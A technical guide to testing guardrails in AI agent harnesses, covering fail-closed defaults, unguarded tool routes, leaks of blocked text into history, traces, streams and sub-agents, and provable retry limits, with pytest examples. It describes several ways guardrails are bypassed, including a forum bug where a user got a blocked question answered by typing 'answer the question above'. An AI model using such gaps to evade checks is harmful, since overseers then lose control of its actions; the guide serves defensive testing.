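
Strict mode covers only guardrails that fail to run. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that when a guardrail detects a violation, the library raises an exception by default. A developer can turn this off with `suppress_tripwire=True` and inspect the results in code, but if that code doesn't check them, the guardrail will detect violations without blocking them. Checks in the library's "preflight" stage run before the model call, but those in its "input" stage run in parallel with it, so even in strict mode the exception may come after the model has started.

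The case for failing open is that it keeps a guardrail's failures from becoming failures of the whole service. The shop makes 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are unsafe. If the guardrail fails on 1% of calls, failing closed stops about 100 permitted calls a day, while failing open lets through one unsafe call every 20 days on average. If an unsafe call does little harm, failing open does less harm overall.

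That calculation assumes that the guardrail fails at random, but the requests that make it fail may be the unusual ones it was meant to check. Akka, which sells a platform for running agents, similarly argues that a check that fails open stops enforcing when traffic is heaviest. OpenAI's guide recommends failing closed for sensitive actions in cybersecurity work if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

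For refunds, failing closed seems right, because a late refund is easier to put right than a wrong one. The harness could also send the call to a person, which delays the customer but keeps the service running. A filter that only keeps conversations on the subject of the shop can fail open. What matters for testing is that the team makes this choice for each guardrail and writes it into a test:

```python
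async def crashes(call):
    raise RuntimeError("guardrail unavailable")

async def hangs(call):
    await asyncio.sleep(3600)

async def returns_nonsense(call):
    return "alow"

@pytest.mark.asyncio
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", [crashes, hangs, returns_nonsense])
async def test_refund_fails_closed(fault):
    refund = SpyTool("refund")
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("refund", ticket="T-17", amount=40),
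        final_text("I could not issue that refund."),
    ])
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund],
                        tool_guardrail=fault, guardrail_timeout=0.1)
    await run_to_end(agent, "Please refund my order.", streaming=False)
    assert model.replies_left == 0
    assert refund.calls == []
```

The refund is $40, an amount the policy permits, so only the fault can stop it. With $900, a second check on the amount might block the call and hide the fact that the guardrail fails open. For a guardrail that should fail open, the last line would require exactly one call. The `hangs` case also checks that the harness has a time limit. Without one, the refund never runs and everything else stalls too, so the test needs an outer time limit to report the failure.

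An invalid verdict from the guardrail is the easiest fault to overlook because it raises no error. If the code blocks a call only when `verdict == "block"`, any unexpected value, such as a misspelling or an empty reply, lets the call through. Using `if verdict != "allow"` as the condition for blocking stops the call in those cases.

OpenAI's guide includes an example guardrail that uses a model to check whether a question is maths homework. If the model's answer is missing, the JavaScript version treats it as "not homework" and lets the question through, while the Python version raises an error. A similar example in the JavaScript documentation has the condition reversed, so the guardrail trips on everything except homework, a mistake that one passing case and one failing case would have exposed.

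### Every route to the effect

All of these tests cover calls that pass through the guardrail, but complete mediation requires every route to an effect to pass through it. If the shop's agent has a second tool, `adjust_order`, that credits the customer's card when it removes an item, a guardrail on `refund` does not control that credit. The agent could also pass the ticket to another agent with its own refund tool, which the guardrail does not control either.

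Frameworks differ in which routes they cover. OpenAI lists what tool guardrails cover in the Python version of its kit. In the table, MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers.

| Route to an effect | Does a tool guardrail check it? |
|---|---|
| A function tool with a guardrail attached | yes, on every call |
| A function tool with none attached | no |
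| Hosted tools: web search, file search, hosted MCP, code interpreter, image generation | no |
| Built-in tools: computer control, shell, applying patches to files | no |
| A handoff of the conversation to another agent | no |
| Another agent used as a tool | no direct option, but that agent's own function tools can have guardrails |

The hosted MCP row matters most for the shop, because a payment company could offer refunds through a hosted MCP server. OpenAI documents similar gaps in the JavaScript version and explains that a handoff looks like a function tool to the model but takes a different path through the harness.

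When a developer uses OpenAI's Guardrails library with the Agents SDK, only its detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that the agent reads) runs before and after each tool call. The library's other checks, such as the one for personal data, run on the agent's input and final output. The personal-data check therefore doesn't inspect the text of outgoing emails, which is an argument to a tool call, though a team that configures the check may assume it does.

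The Rust guardrails in *Crate adk_guardrail* validate only user messages and model responses and never receive a tool call. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* describes three ways to connect its software to Python agents built with OpenAI's kit. Two of them can block a call, and the third only supplies the conversation's identifier.

A test can find most of these gaps by listing the tools that the finished agent has. In OpenAI's Python kit, a function tool stores its checks in an attribute named `tool_input_guardrails`:

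```python
READ_ONLY = {"look_up_order"}     # a person has reviewed each entry

def test_every_tool_with_effects_has_a_guardrail():
    tools = all_tools(build_agent())
    assert tools
    unguarded = [
        tool.name for tool in tools
        if tool.name not in READ_ONLY
        and not getattr(tool, "tool_input_guardrails", None)
    ]
    assert unguarded == []
```

The invented helper `all_tools` has to follow handoffs, agents used as tools, and connected MCP servers, where a forgotten tool is likely to be. The line `assert tools` keeps the test from passing on an empty list. A hosted tool has no guardrail attribute, so the test correctly reports it as unguarded. When a developer adds a tool, the test fails until someone attaches a guardrail or adds the tool to the list of exceptions, where a reviewer will notice it.

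Security scanners already check for a simpler version of this fault. Xygeni's *Tool-invoking agent without input guardrail* rule flags any agent that has at least one tool and no input guardrail, and rates the problem high severity. But an agent with an input guardrail and an unprotected refund tool would still pass.

A behavioural test is stronger than checking that a guardrail is attached, because an attached guardrail may still do nothing. The tester replaces the guardrail's decision with one that blocks everything, replaces each tool with a spy, and has the scripted model call every tool on the list once. If the spy for a tool outside the read-only list records a call, that tool has a route around the guardrail. The test does not depend on how a framework stores its guardrails, so it still works when the framework or its version changes.

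Both tests are easier to pass if the check sits in the harness's dispatch step rather than on each tool. In an example for its Strands Agents kit, AWS registers one object that checks user messages, tool parameters before execution, and tool results. Any tool a developer adds later then gets the same checks automatically.

Neither test can find a route that is missing from the list of tools. If the agent has a shell tool and the payment service's key is on the same machine, a shell command can issue a refund without calling `refund`. Giving the key only to the code behind the guardrail prevents this, and a test can confirm that the shell has no access to it. An outside MCP server may also add a tool after the tests have run, so the harness can repeat the inventory each time it connects to a server and abort startup if it finds an unguarded tool.

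### Checking the text or checking the call

Some guardrails use what the agent writes to decide whether its tools may run. This is a weak check for the refund policy because the agent can write "I'll take care of that refund" whether the call is for $40 or $900.

*RAIL Guard* compares the two approaches across four models, using tool-call scenarios in finance, healthcare data, email, databases and system administration. Three annotators had agreed on which actions were unsafe.

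| Condition | Runs with an unsafe call executed |
|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% |
| Check on the agent's text | 8.1% |
| Check on the proposed tool call | 7.7% |
| Check on the call, and a blocked agent may revise its plan | 7.1% |

The difference between checking the text and checking the call is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.744), and both guardrails missed most of the unsafe calls. The better check varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.4% of runs were unsafe under the text check and 6.8% under the call check, while the call check did better with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the Claude result to the model not calling tools when it refuses in text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude would have behaved the same way without a guardrail, and 8.0% of its runs without one were unsafe.

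The reporting has problems too. The paper states that each model had 400 runs per condition, but Gemini's 9.6% without a guardrail would then be 38.4 runs. The percentages for individual models all fit 250 runs. Task completion is 70–71% in the text but 34–38% in a figure, which weakens the claim that the guardrail doesn't reduce task completion. The researchers also work for the company that makes the guardrail. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either approach.

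The study of agents with written procedures found a much larger benefit from checking calls. Checking each proposed call before execution cut the share of runs with an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points on three benchmarks. The study did not compare this guardrail with a check on text, and there was more unsafe behaviour to prevent. With the procedures and no guardrail, some agents executed an unsafe action in more than 80% of harmful tasks. In the *RAIL Guard* experiment, even a perfect guardrail could have cut the rate by only 10.6 points.

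## Checking that blocked content goes no further

A guardrail can block text as well as actions. Suppose the support agent calls `look_up_order` for ticket T-17, and a database error causes the call to return another customer's address. The lookup does no harm, so counting calls doesn't help. A check on the tool's response blocks the result, and the harness gives the model a notice instead. But the address may already be in a cache, a trace or the session history, and from there it can reach a later prompt or an email.

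Containment means that nothing downstream depends on the content of text that a guardrail has blocked. To test it, a team compares two runs that are identical except for the blocked text. For example, the blocked text might be a lookup result that contains a different address in each run. Every later message, tool call and stored item must be the same in both runs.

### Comparing two runs

The comparison comes from computer security, where the property's name is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a system with several users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, P(*w*) the same sequence without the first group's commands, and out(*w*) what a user in the second group sees at the end. Noninterference requires, for every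 *w* and every such user,

out(*w*) = out(P(*w*))

For example, if a file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting it as nonexistent to the second group, whatever the first group has since written to it.

For a guardrail, it works better to replace the text than to delete it. If only one run had blocked text, only that run would contain a rejection notice, and the two would differ even with perfect containment. So the guardrail must block something in both. If R(*x*) is the record of everything the harness sends or stores from the moment the text *x* arrives, containment requires

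R(*x*) = R(*x*′)

for any two texts that the guardrail blocks for the same reason. The record starts before the verdict because a streamed answer can reach the user before the verdict does.

Under this definition, revealing that text was blocked does not count as a leak. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal study of prompt injection, similarly compares only runs that make certain requests at the same positions, so whether a request occurs does not count as a leak. The reason for a block needs more thought, since a notice such as "contains a postal address" describes the blocked text. If the team accepts revealing that much, both texts in the test pair should be postal addresses.

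The comparison also has to ignore timestamps, random identifiers and timing, because a longer text can take longer to check. Tool order can matter too. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran one agent twice on 400 simulated attacks, changing only Python's hash seed, which affected the order in which the harness listed the tools. The outcome changed in 59 cases. A containment test should fix the seed and the tool order, or the prompts may differ for reasons unrelated to the blocked text.

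A single run can reveal a forbidden refund, but as Bounite and Iklassov point out, no single run can show a violation of noninterference. If the blocked address is in Leeds, an email that mentions Leeds may be harmless. It becomes evidence of a leak if the test is run again with a blocked address in York and the email then mentions York instead.

A scripted model gives the same replies in both runs, so the test has to compare the prompts the harness sends. If every later prompt is the same, a live model can't learn the blocked text either, and the probabilities of its replies are the same in both runs. This reasoning fails if the model provider stores the conversation on its own servers, because the harness's requests then contain only part of what the model receives.

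### Eight places to look

| Place | How blocked text gets there | What the test asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Text streamed to the user | the harness forwards an answer before the verdict | the user's app received no part of the text |
| Conversation history | the harness saves a message before checking it | the next turn's prompt does not contain it |
| Long-term memory | a background job summarises the raw conversation | the memory is the same in both runs |
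| Caches | the harness caches a tool's result before the check | a repeated call gives the model the notice again |
| Error messages | an exception quotes the value that caused it | no error sent to the model or the user contains it |
| Traces | monitoring software copies every input and output | the exported trace does not contain it |
| Messages to other agents | a sub-agent inherits the whole conversation | the sub-agent's first prompt does not contain it |
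| Feedback for the model's next try | the rejection message quotes the text | the message is the same in both runs |

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends one filter for replies to users, messages between agents, memory writes and logs. Memory also needs a separate test. For example, AWS's memory service filters personal data out of long-term records by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original events.

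Some harnesses save checkpoints so that a long run can resume after a crash. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* explains that the text under review passes through the checkpointing software in such a run, so the test should search the checkpoint store too.

What a trace records can depend on settings. Pydantic never records the value that a redaction removed, and it attaches the refusal message to a trace only if the developer has turned on content tracing. In AWS's Strands kit, the event that announces a redaction has an optional field for the original content, according to the Strands Agents reference. An example in AWS's Strands guide tries out a guardrail without enforcing it and prints the first 100 characters of any message it would have blocked. If a team turns on enforcement but forgets to remove that line, blocked text will go into the log. A team may deliberately allow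 blocked content in a restricted audit store, and the test should name that exception.

A guardrail's feedback can leak blocked content to the model. Pydantic's check on tool results also covers error messages that the tool raises, but not the guardrail's own instruction to try again, so a guardrail that replies "remove 14 Quillmark Road" gives the model the address. If the guardrail blocks the model's answer and asks for a better one, the model needs to see its draft, so the test has to exempt the prompt containing the draft and check everything else.

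A user of Archestra, a platform that applies policies to tool calls, reported the opposite problem. The notice that replaced a blocked result did not mention that the call had run, and the model's next message was misleading. If the blocked result were a refund receipt, the model could issue the refund again. The test should check that the notice states that the call ran and that only its result is missing.

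### Blocked messages that stayed in the history

Many harnesses send the whole conversation with each request, so a blocked message left in the history reaches the model on the next turn. *Blocked messages … are still included in later LLM context/history*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes how to reproduce this. The reporter set up a hook (user code that runs before Cursor sends a prompt) to block messages containing "basketball". Cursor blocked a question about the best basketball player in history, but when the reporter then typed "answer the question above", the model answered it. Cursor confirmed the bug and suggested starting a new chat after a block, but the reporter objected that this loses all the agent's context.

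A one-turn test would have missed this bug, because the hook worked on the first turn. The second turn should also include a harmless question that the agent must answer, because blocked text left in the conversation could make the guardrail block follow-up questions too. AWS gives this as its reason for overwriting blocked user input in Strands. Strands does not overwrite blocked model output unless the developer turns that on.

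Overwriting can also replace the wrong message. In April 2026, giulio-leone proposed a fix to Strands titled *guardrail redact targets last user message, not trailing LTM context*. The code had treated the last message as the user's. With long-term memory on, the last message was stored context about the user, so Strands overwrote the context and left the blocked message in place.

The test that came with the fix checked that at least one user message had been overwritten. A reviewer asked for it to check the exact final state of the conversation instead. According to the reviewer, the test adds a new user message after the memory message. With the messages in that order, the faulty code would have picked the right one, so the test would probably have passed without the fix.

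Pydantic documents another way for a blocked message to stay in the history. If one check redacts a prompt and a later check blocks it, the harness never saves the redacted version, so the original stays in the history. Pydantic suggests putting the redactor last when this matters. But then a prompt never reaches the redactor if an earlier check blocks it, so the team should test that case too.

Application code can cause the same fault without any bug in the framework. OpenAI advises developers to add a message to the stored conversation only after the guardrails have passed it.

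### The marker method

The quickest way to find a leak is to put a unique string into the text, block it, and search everywhere for the string. A made-up street name is a good marker for the shop, since it won't turn up by coincidence and the guardrail will still recognise the text as an address. The test below combines the search with the two-run comparison:

```python
A = "14 Quillmark Road"
B = "27 Fernhaven Road"

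@pytest.mark.asyncio
async def test_blocked_result_goes_no_further():
    a = await two_turns(lookup_returns=A)
    b = await two_turns(lookup_returns=B)
    assert a.blocked == b.blocked == ["look_up_order"]
    assert places_containing("Quillmark", a) == set()
    assert a.places == b.places

@pytest.mark.asyncio
async def test_the_search_can_find_the_marker():
    a = await two_turns(lookup_returns=A, result_guardrail=allow_everything)
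    assert {"prompts", "history", "traces"} <= places_containing("Quillmark", a)
```

The helper `two_turns`, invented for this example, builds the agent with the production function, empty stores and a fixed clock. The scripted model looks up the order and answers on the first turn, then emails the customer on the second. The helper waits for background jobs such as memory summaries to finish, then collects the contents of all eight places and the arguments of every later tool call.

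The second test turns the guardrail off and checks that the search finds the marker everywhere permitted text normally goes. Without this test, the first test would pass even if it searched the wrong database, because it would find nothing there.

A search for a marker misses three kinds of leak:

- **Encoding.** A web address turns the spaces into `%20`, a compressed trace contains no readable text, and a stream may split the street name in two.
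- **Paraphrase.** A memory summary might mention "a neighbour in Leeds" without naming the street.
- **A changed decision.** If the blocked text was a note that the kettle arrived broken, the agent might issue a refund because of it without repeating a word.

The two-run comparison catches the encoded leaks because two different addresses normally remain different after encoding. The other two leaks can occur only if some model received the text, so the test has to compare the prompts sent to every model, including the one that writes memory summaries. If the test compared only the summariser's output, a scripted summariser would hide the leak by returning the same summary in both runs.

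Some designs deliberately let one model read untrusted text. In the dual-LLM pattern, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* analyses, a separate model without tools reads the text and answers questions about it. Its answers may depend on the text, so requiring identical results when the text changes is too strict. The team instead has to run live models and measure how much the text affects the outcome.

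Live runs can differ even with the same text, and Bounite and Iklassov use the term "floor" for the rate at which identical runs disagree. Comparing runs in pairs can hide a real effect. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 50% of runs with one text and 60% with the other. If each pair has one run with each text, the two runs disagree in 50% of pairs, which is the same as the floor for the first text. The team has to compare the two refund rates instead. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, telling 50% from 60% takes about 390 runs with each text.

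An agent can still misbehave after a block, even when containment is perfect. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), replacing rejected text with a notice reduced the text's success rate to zero in 140 of 148 combinations of model and scenario. In the other eight, the remaining successes came from the surrounding conversation. The comparison would not detect that effect, because the conversation would be the same in both runs.

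### A streamed answer that the guardrail judges too late

A customer asks where a parcel is. The model begins its answer with another customer's address and continues with three sentences about delivery times. The harness sends each piece of the answer to the customer as the model produces it, but the output guardrail checks only the complete answer. By the time the guardrail returns "block", the customer has read the address. The app can replace the text with an apology, but the customer may remember the address or have taken a screenshot.

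OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that when a developer turns on streaming in its Guardrails library, violating content may appear briefly before a guardrail triggers. Portkey, a gateway for model requests, sends the guardrail verdict in the last piece of the stream. The verdict is "informational only", so the application has to act on it. Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* describes the same problem in an AI module for websites.

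The alternative is to hold text back until the guardrail has checked it. By default, Microsoft collects a stretch of text, checks it, releases it and repeats this until the answer ends. Its asynchronous option is faster, but the check finishes late, so the application must remove any blocked text it has already shown. Pydantic's `StreamGuardrail` holds each part of a reply until it is complete. If the reply is a single block of text, the customer waits as long for the first word as they would without streaming.

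To test this, the tester scripts a stream with the marker at the start and holds back the guardrail's verdict, as in the earlier test for the race between guardrail and tool. The user's app must receive only what the guardrail has already passed. A marker at the end is less useful, because a late verdict may still arrive in time to stop the last piece. The assertion should cover everything the app received, since the final screen may show only the apology. Comparing two runs also reveals fragments such as "14 Quill", which a search for the whole street name would miss.

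If the harness checks text in chunks, an address may be split across two of them, such as "14 Quill" and "mark Road", and the guardrail may recognise neither part as an address. To catch this, the test can move the boundary through the address one character at a time. A harmless answer must also arrive complete and in order, because a buffer that never releases its last chunk would pass every case where content should be blocked.

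The test has to use the same streaming function as the real application. Pydantic's `StreamGuardrail` covers the event stream, but not text that the application reads through `run_stream()`, which can expose the start of an answer before the guardrail's verdict. Replacing text in the event stream also leaves the original in the message history, where it can carry over into the next turn.

### A sub-agent whose output nobody checks

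Suppose the shop adds an orders agent that the support agent can call as a tool. The support agent has an output guardrail against personal data. The orders agent returns a summary containing another customer's address, and the support agent emails it to the customer it is helping. Its final answer is "I have emailed you the details." The guardrail checks only this answer and correctly allows it, because it contains no personal data.

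The guardrail did not fail here, because the harness never passed it the summary or the email. If the support agent instead hands the whole conversation to the orders agent, the orders agent gives the final answer. In OpenAI's kit, the support agent's output guardrail therefore does not run. In Pydantic's framework, input guardrails do not check a sub-agent's output when it enters another agent's prompt.

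The two-run comparison needs a change for this case because it starts from a blocked text, and here nothing is blocked. The tester instead scripts the orders agent to return the marker address and checks that some guardrail received that text, that it returned "block", and that neither the support agent's next prompt nor the spy for `send_email` contains the marker. The first check distinguishes a guardrail that misjudged the address from one that never ran, which need different repairs.

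One fix is to put the orders agent inside an ordinary function tool and check that tool's output. OpenAI's tool guardrails can replace the output with a rejection message before the support agent's model receives it. Another fix is to check the arguments of `send_email`, which also catches addresses from other sources. The output check is still useful because it keeps the address out of the support agent's history.

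Blocked text can also reach a sub-agent. In the LangGraph forum thread *How to handle state updates in multi-agent system?*, mushroom88888888 asked how to clear messages that had triggered a guardrail before sub-agents received them. The reply suggested removing the message from the supervising agent's state or starting a new thread. To test either approach, the tester blocks a message at the support agent, has the scripted model call the orders agent on the next turn, and searches the orders agent's first prompt for the blocked text.

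A filter between agents can easily block too much. AWS warns that if masking rules are too broad, users start working around the filter. The orders agent, for example, may need to send the customer's own address to a delivery tool. The tests should include that address as a passing case and check that the spy for the delivery tool receives it unchanged.

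## Retry budgets and proof that the loop stops

The model may request a $900 refund again after a guardrail blocks it. It may also repeat an order lookup after a database error, often with good reason. Repetition takes time and money, and because guardrails are fallible, each new refund request could be wrongly approved. The harness therefore needs a retry limit, and before running the agent, the team should be able to calculate the maximum number of tries.

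### Attempts, budgets and end states

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the terms precisely enough to prove theorems about them. The loop has a worker, such as an agent, and a gate, which is a check that the worker can't modify. Each attempt runs the worker once and then the gate once. The loop repeats until the gate accepts the work or the budget runs out. The paper's gate judges finished work, whereas a refund guardrail judges a proposed call, but attempts are counted the same way.

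A retry is any attempt after the first, so *b* retries mean *b* + 1 attempts. A harness with `max_retries=3` can call a tool four times.

The budget is the set of limits that the developer declares before the run. It includes a maximum number of attempts, *m*, and may include a no-progress window, *w*, which ends the loop after *w* attempts in a row that achieve nothing. Other limits can cover time, tokens or money. A run ends in one of five states:

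| End state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| done | the check accepted the result | the refund is in the payment records |
| halted | the budget ran out first | the order lookup failed on every attempt |
| paused | the run is waiting for a person | a $300 refund needs approval |
| killed | someone or something stopped the run from outside | an operator switched the agent off |
| error | the check could not reach a verdict | the guardrail's own model is unavailable |

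A test should name the exact state it expects. "Halted" means the agent used all its attempts and failed, while "error" means the harness couldn't determine whether the agent failed. If a test accepts either state, it can pass even when the guardrail is broken.

Whether a task is done has to depend on the check, not on the agent's claim to have finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to an agent harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration".

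### Why a single loop stops

Simplified into Python, the loop looks like this:

```python
attempts = 0
while attempts < max_attempts:
    attempts += 1
    result = worker()
    verdict = gate(result)
    if verdict == "pass":
        return "done"
    if verdict == "cannot tell":
        return "error"
    if no_progress_in_last(window):
        return "halted"
return "halted"
```

The loop stops after at most *m* passes. The counter starts at zero, each pass adds one, and no line lowers it, so after *t* passes it equals *t*. After *m* passes the `while` condition is false and the loop ends, unless a `return` has already ended it.

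The proof assumes that each run of the worker and the gate ends by itself. If a lookup hangs during the first attempt, the loop never reaches its limit on attempts, so every call needs its own time limit. The proof also assumes that nothing resets the counter, but a crash and restart can easily reset it.

The no-progress window can stop the loop before it reaches the maximum number of attempts. If the last useful attempt was number *j* (zero if there was none), the loop makes at most min(*m*, *j* + *w*) attempts. With a maximum of *m* = 10 and a window of *w* = 3, an agent that never makes progress stops after three attempts, and one that makes no progress after its fourth attempt stops after seven. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four such cases with a scripted worker, and the number of attempts matched the formula each time.

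The window works only if the harness measures progress correctly. If the harness counts any new wording from the model as progress, the window never ends the loop, although the maximum still does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar fault in their own software. It compared the worker's files with a snapshot from the start of the run, so one early change made every later attempt look productive. To catch this fault, the scripted worker in a test has to make one useful change and then stall, because a worker that never changes anything would not trigger it.

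A loop can stop without achieving anything. In one experiment, an agent halted at its limit on every task because it lacked permission to write files.

### Limits that multiply

Systems often have retry limits in several layers, and these limits multiply. Suppose the order database is down. The network client sends each request up to 3 times, the tool wrapper calls the client up to 3 times, and the agent's model requests the lookup in 4 successive steps. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 calls to the database. If each takes ten seconds to time out, the customer waits six minutes to learn that the lookup failed. If the three settings count only retries after the first attempt, the total is 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 calls.

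Each limit looks reasonable to the developer who set it, and will still look reasonable in a test if a badly placed spy misses some of the calls. A spy that replaces the whole tool, including its wrapper, records 4 calls, and one that replaces the network client records 12. The test has to count calls at a stand-in for the database itself, behind the client, because only that stand-in records all 36.

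The simplest remedy is to let one layer retry and limit the others to a single attempt. The network client is a good choice for retrying after a dropped connection, but only the agent can correct a wrong ticket number. Alternatively, the harness can pass a single retry budget down through all the layers.

The wrapper must also distinguish a guardrail's block from a network failure. If the harness reports a block by raising an exception, and the wrapper retries after every exception, the guardrail receives the same refund request three times. These retries are only wasteful if the guardrail checks an amount limit, but a model that judges text may block the request at first and then allow it on a retry.

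### When a late failure restarts earlier steps

Some agents follow a workflow of several steps, each with its own limit on attempts. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes fixing the plan in advance as a graph with no cycles. The number of steps is then fixed, so execution is finite, and the total number of attempts cannot exceed the sum of the limits. This argument assumes that a finished step is never run again.

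Real workflows often need to return to an earlier step. Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order (at most 3 attempts), calculates the refund (at most 2) and writes to the customer (at most 4). If all four drafts of the letter fail their check, the lookup may have found the wrong order, so the agent should restart from the lookup. The restart has to reset the remaining attempts for each step it repeats, or those steps would have none left. But the reset raises the count of remaining attempts, so the proof for a single loop no longer works.

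Bhardwaj and colleagues prove termination for this case with a repair budget, *R*, which limits the number of restarts in the whole run and which no restart refills. If step *i* has a limit of *mᵢ* attempts, then

total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *mₙ*)

The proof tracks the number of restarts left and the number of attempts left, and compares these pairs first by restarts, then by attempts. With *R* = 2, the shop's workflow starts at (2, 9). Each attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A restart can raise it to 9 again but uses up one restart, so going from (2, 0) to (1, 9) is still a decrease. A pair of whole numbers that can't go below zero can't keep decreasing in this order forever, so the loop must stop. The run has at most three passes of nine attempts, or 27 attempts in total.

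The workflow can reach 27 step attempts. In each pass, the lookup succeeds on its third attempt, the calculation on its second, and all four letters fail. If a restart went back only to the calculation, the maximum would be 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser formula because anyone can calculate it from the settings without tracing which steps a restart repeats. The bound excludes time spent waiting for a person. It also counts only attempts at steps, so retries inside a tool still multiply the total.

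Separate repair budgets can fail to stop a loop. Suppose one step checks that a letter contains the full refund terms and the next checks that it is under 100 words. Each check can restart the writing step once, and each restart resets the other check's budget. The agent writes a complete letter that is too long, so the length check restarts the writing step. The agent then writes a short letter without the terms, so the terms check restarts the step, which resets the length check's budget. The agent writes the long letter again. This can repeat forever without either check exceeding its limit.

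Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the danger with two steps that repair each other while both counters still show restarts left. The loop can continue forever only if something refills the counters. Otherwise, the number of restarts could not exceed the sum of the two counters, and the run would end. A single counter for the whole run is still safer because there is no reason to refill it. Their software will not start a workflow that allows restarts but does not declare *R*.

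### How often a limit is missing

Agent frameworks generally offer a limit on steps or turns, but applications don't always use it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that reads source code without running it. It looks for paths that lead from a model or tool call back to another such call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

The code analysis covered 6,549 Python repositories that use any of eight agent frameworks and produced 340 candidates. A language model discarded most of them, leaving 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, agreed on 94.6%, and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects. Retries without a limit were the largest group, with 17 findings. Another 16 were tool-call loops and 14 were conversations between agents, also without a limit.

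One confirmed case of a retry loop with no limit is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as an example for developers. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the loop would continue, and each call would cost more because the conversation grows.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not an estimate of how many agents lack a limit. The tool covers only Python and eight frameworks, and it missed 7 loops that were found in a comparison with two other methods. It caught 68 confirmed loops in the first analysis but only 64 and 60 in repeat runs, because the language model discarded different candidates. Reviewers confirmed a loop when they found no effective limit in the code, not by watching an agent run forever.

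In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that the tool did not detect, such as a framework default. Mistaking an unbounded loop for a bounded one is more dangerous. For example, a turn limit on an agent does not bound an outer loop that restarts the agent whenever an evaluator rejects its answer.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Khan looked for projects and issues that mentioned costs, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is. Another 47 entries record missing budget features and similar gaps. Retry loops are the largest of eight groups, with 27 of the 110 total entries, but two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0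 is chance).

A limit on steps does not limit spending, because one step can be long and expensive. In Khan's live tests with a spending cap of $0.0054, harnesses that only counted steps or turns spent up to 1,395% of that cap. Tools that tracked money did better, but they checked the total after each call, so they allowed one call too many.

### Parallel sub-agents and one budget

Khan also tested three sub-agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each makes one model call that costs 23 units. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checks the balance before its call and records the cost afterwards. All three check the balance before any cost is recorded, so they all proceed and together spend 69 units.

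| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

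The locked versions reserve an estimated 31 units in one atomic step before each call, then return any units the call didn't use. Only one reservation fits into 60 units. In the versions that split the budget, the Rust compiler rejects any program in which two sub-agents use the same share.

The 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times, since Khan set the model to be as repeatable as possible. They show how the fault works but don't estimate how often it occurs in production. Khan wrote the faulty code for the experiment and modelled it on a pattern behind 11 catalogue entries. The last version in the table also used a much shorter prompt, which explains its cost of one unit.

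When the budget of 60 units was split three ways, the sub-agents stayed within the limit only because each share of 20 was too small for any call. A test that checked only whether they exceeded the budget would pass. In the passing case, the row with 100 units, all three sub-agents must run.

A team's own test needs a budget smaller than the sub-agents' combined demand. With a budget of 69 units or more, the sub-agents would stay within it even with the unlocked counter, and the test would miss the fault. The stand-in model should hold each call open until every sub-agent has had time to start, so the result does not depend on which finishes first. The test then checks how many calls began.

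Reserving money in advance also makes an agent stop before it has spent its whole budget. In a live trial with a cap of $0.05, Khan's library served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending $0.0404, because it had reserved 5.64 times the actual cost on average. A test that expects the agent to spend exactly its budget would therefore fail even when the cap works correctly.

### Tests for a loop that should end

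A test of a retry limit makes three checks: the exact number of calls, the end state, and that no further call arrives later. Checking for "at most three calls" is too weak, because a harness that never retries would pass. In this example, with invented helper names, the shop allows three requests to the order database in total:

```python
def keeps_asking(conversation):
    if conversation.last_tool_call_succeeded:
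        return final_text("Your parcel is on its way.")
    return tool_call("look_up_order", ticket="T-17")

@pytest.mark.parametrize("failures, state", [(2, "done"), (1000, "halted")])
def test_lookup_makes_exactly_three_requests(failures, state):
    clock = FakeClock()
    database = FakeOrderDatabase(failures=failures)
    agent = build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(keeps_asking),
                        order_database=database, clock=clock)
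    run = agent.run("Where is my parcel?")
    assert run.state == state
    assert len(database.requests) == 3
    clock.advance(hours=1)
    assert len(database.requests) == 3
```

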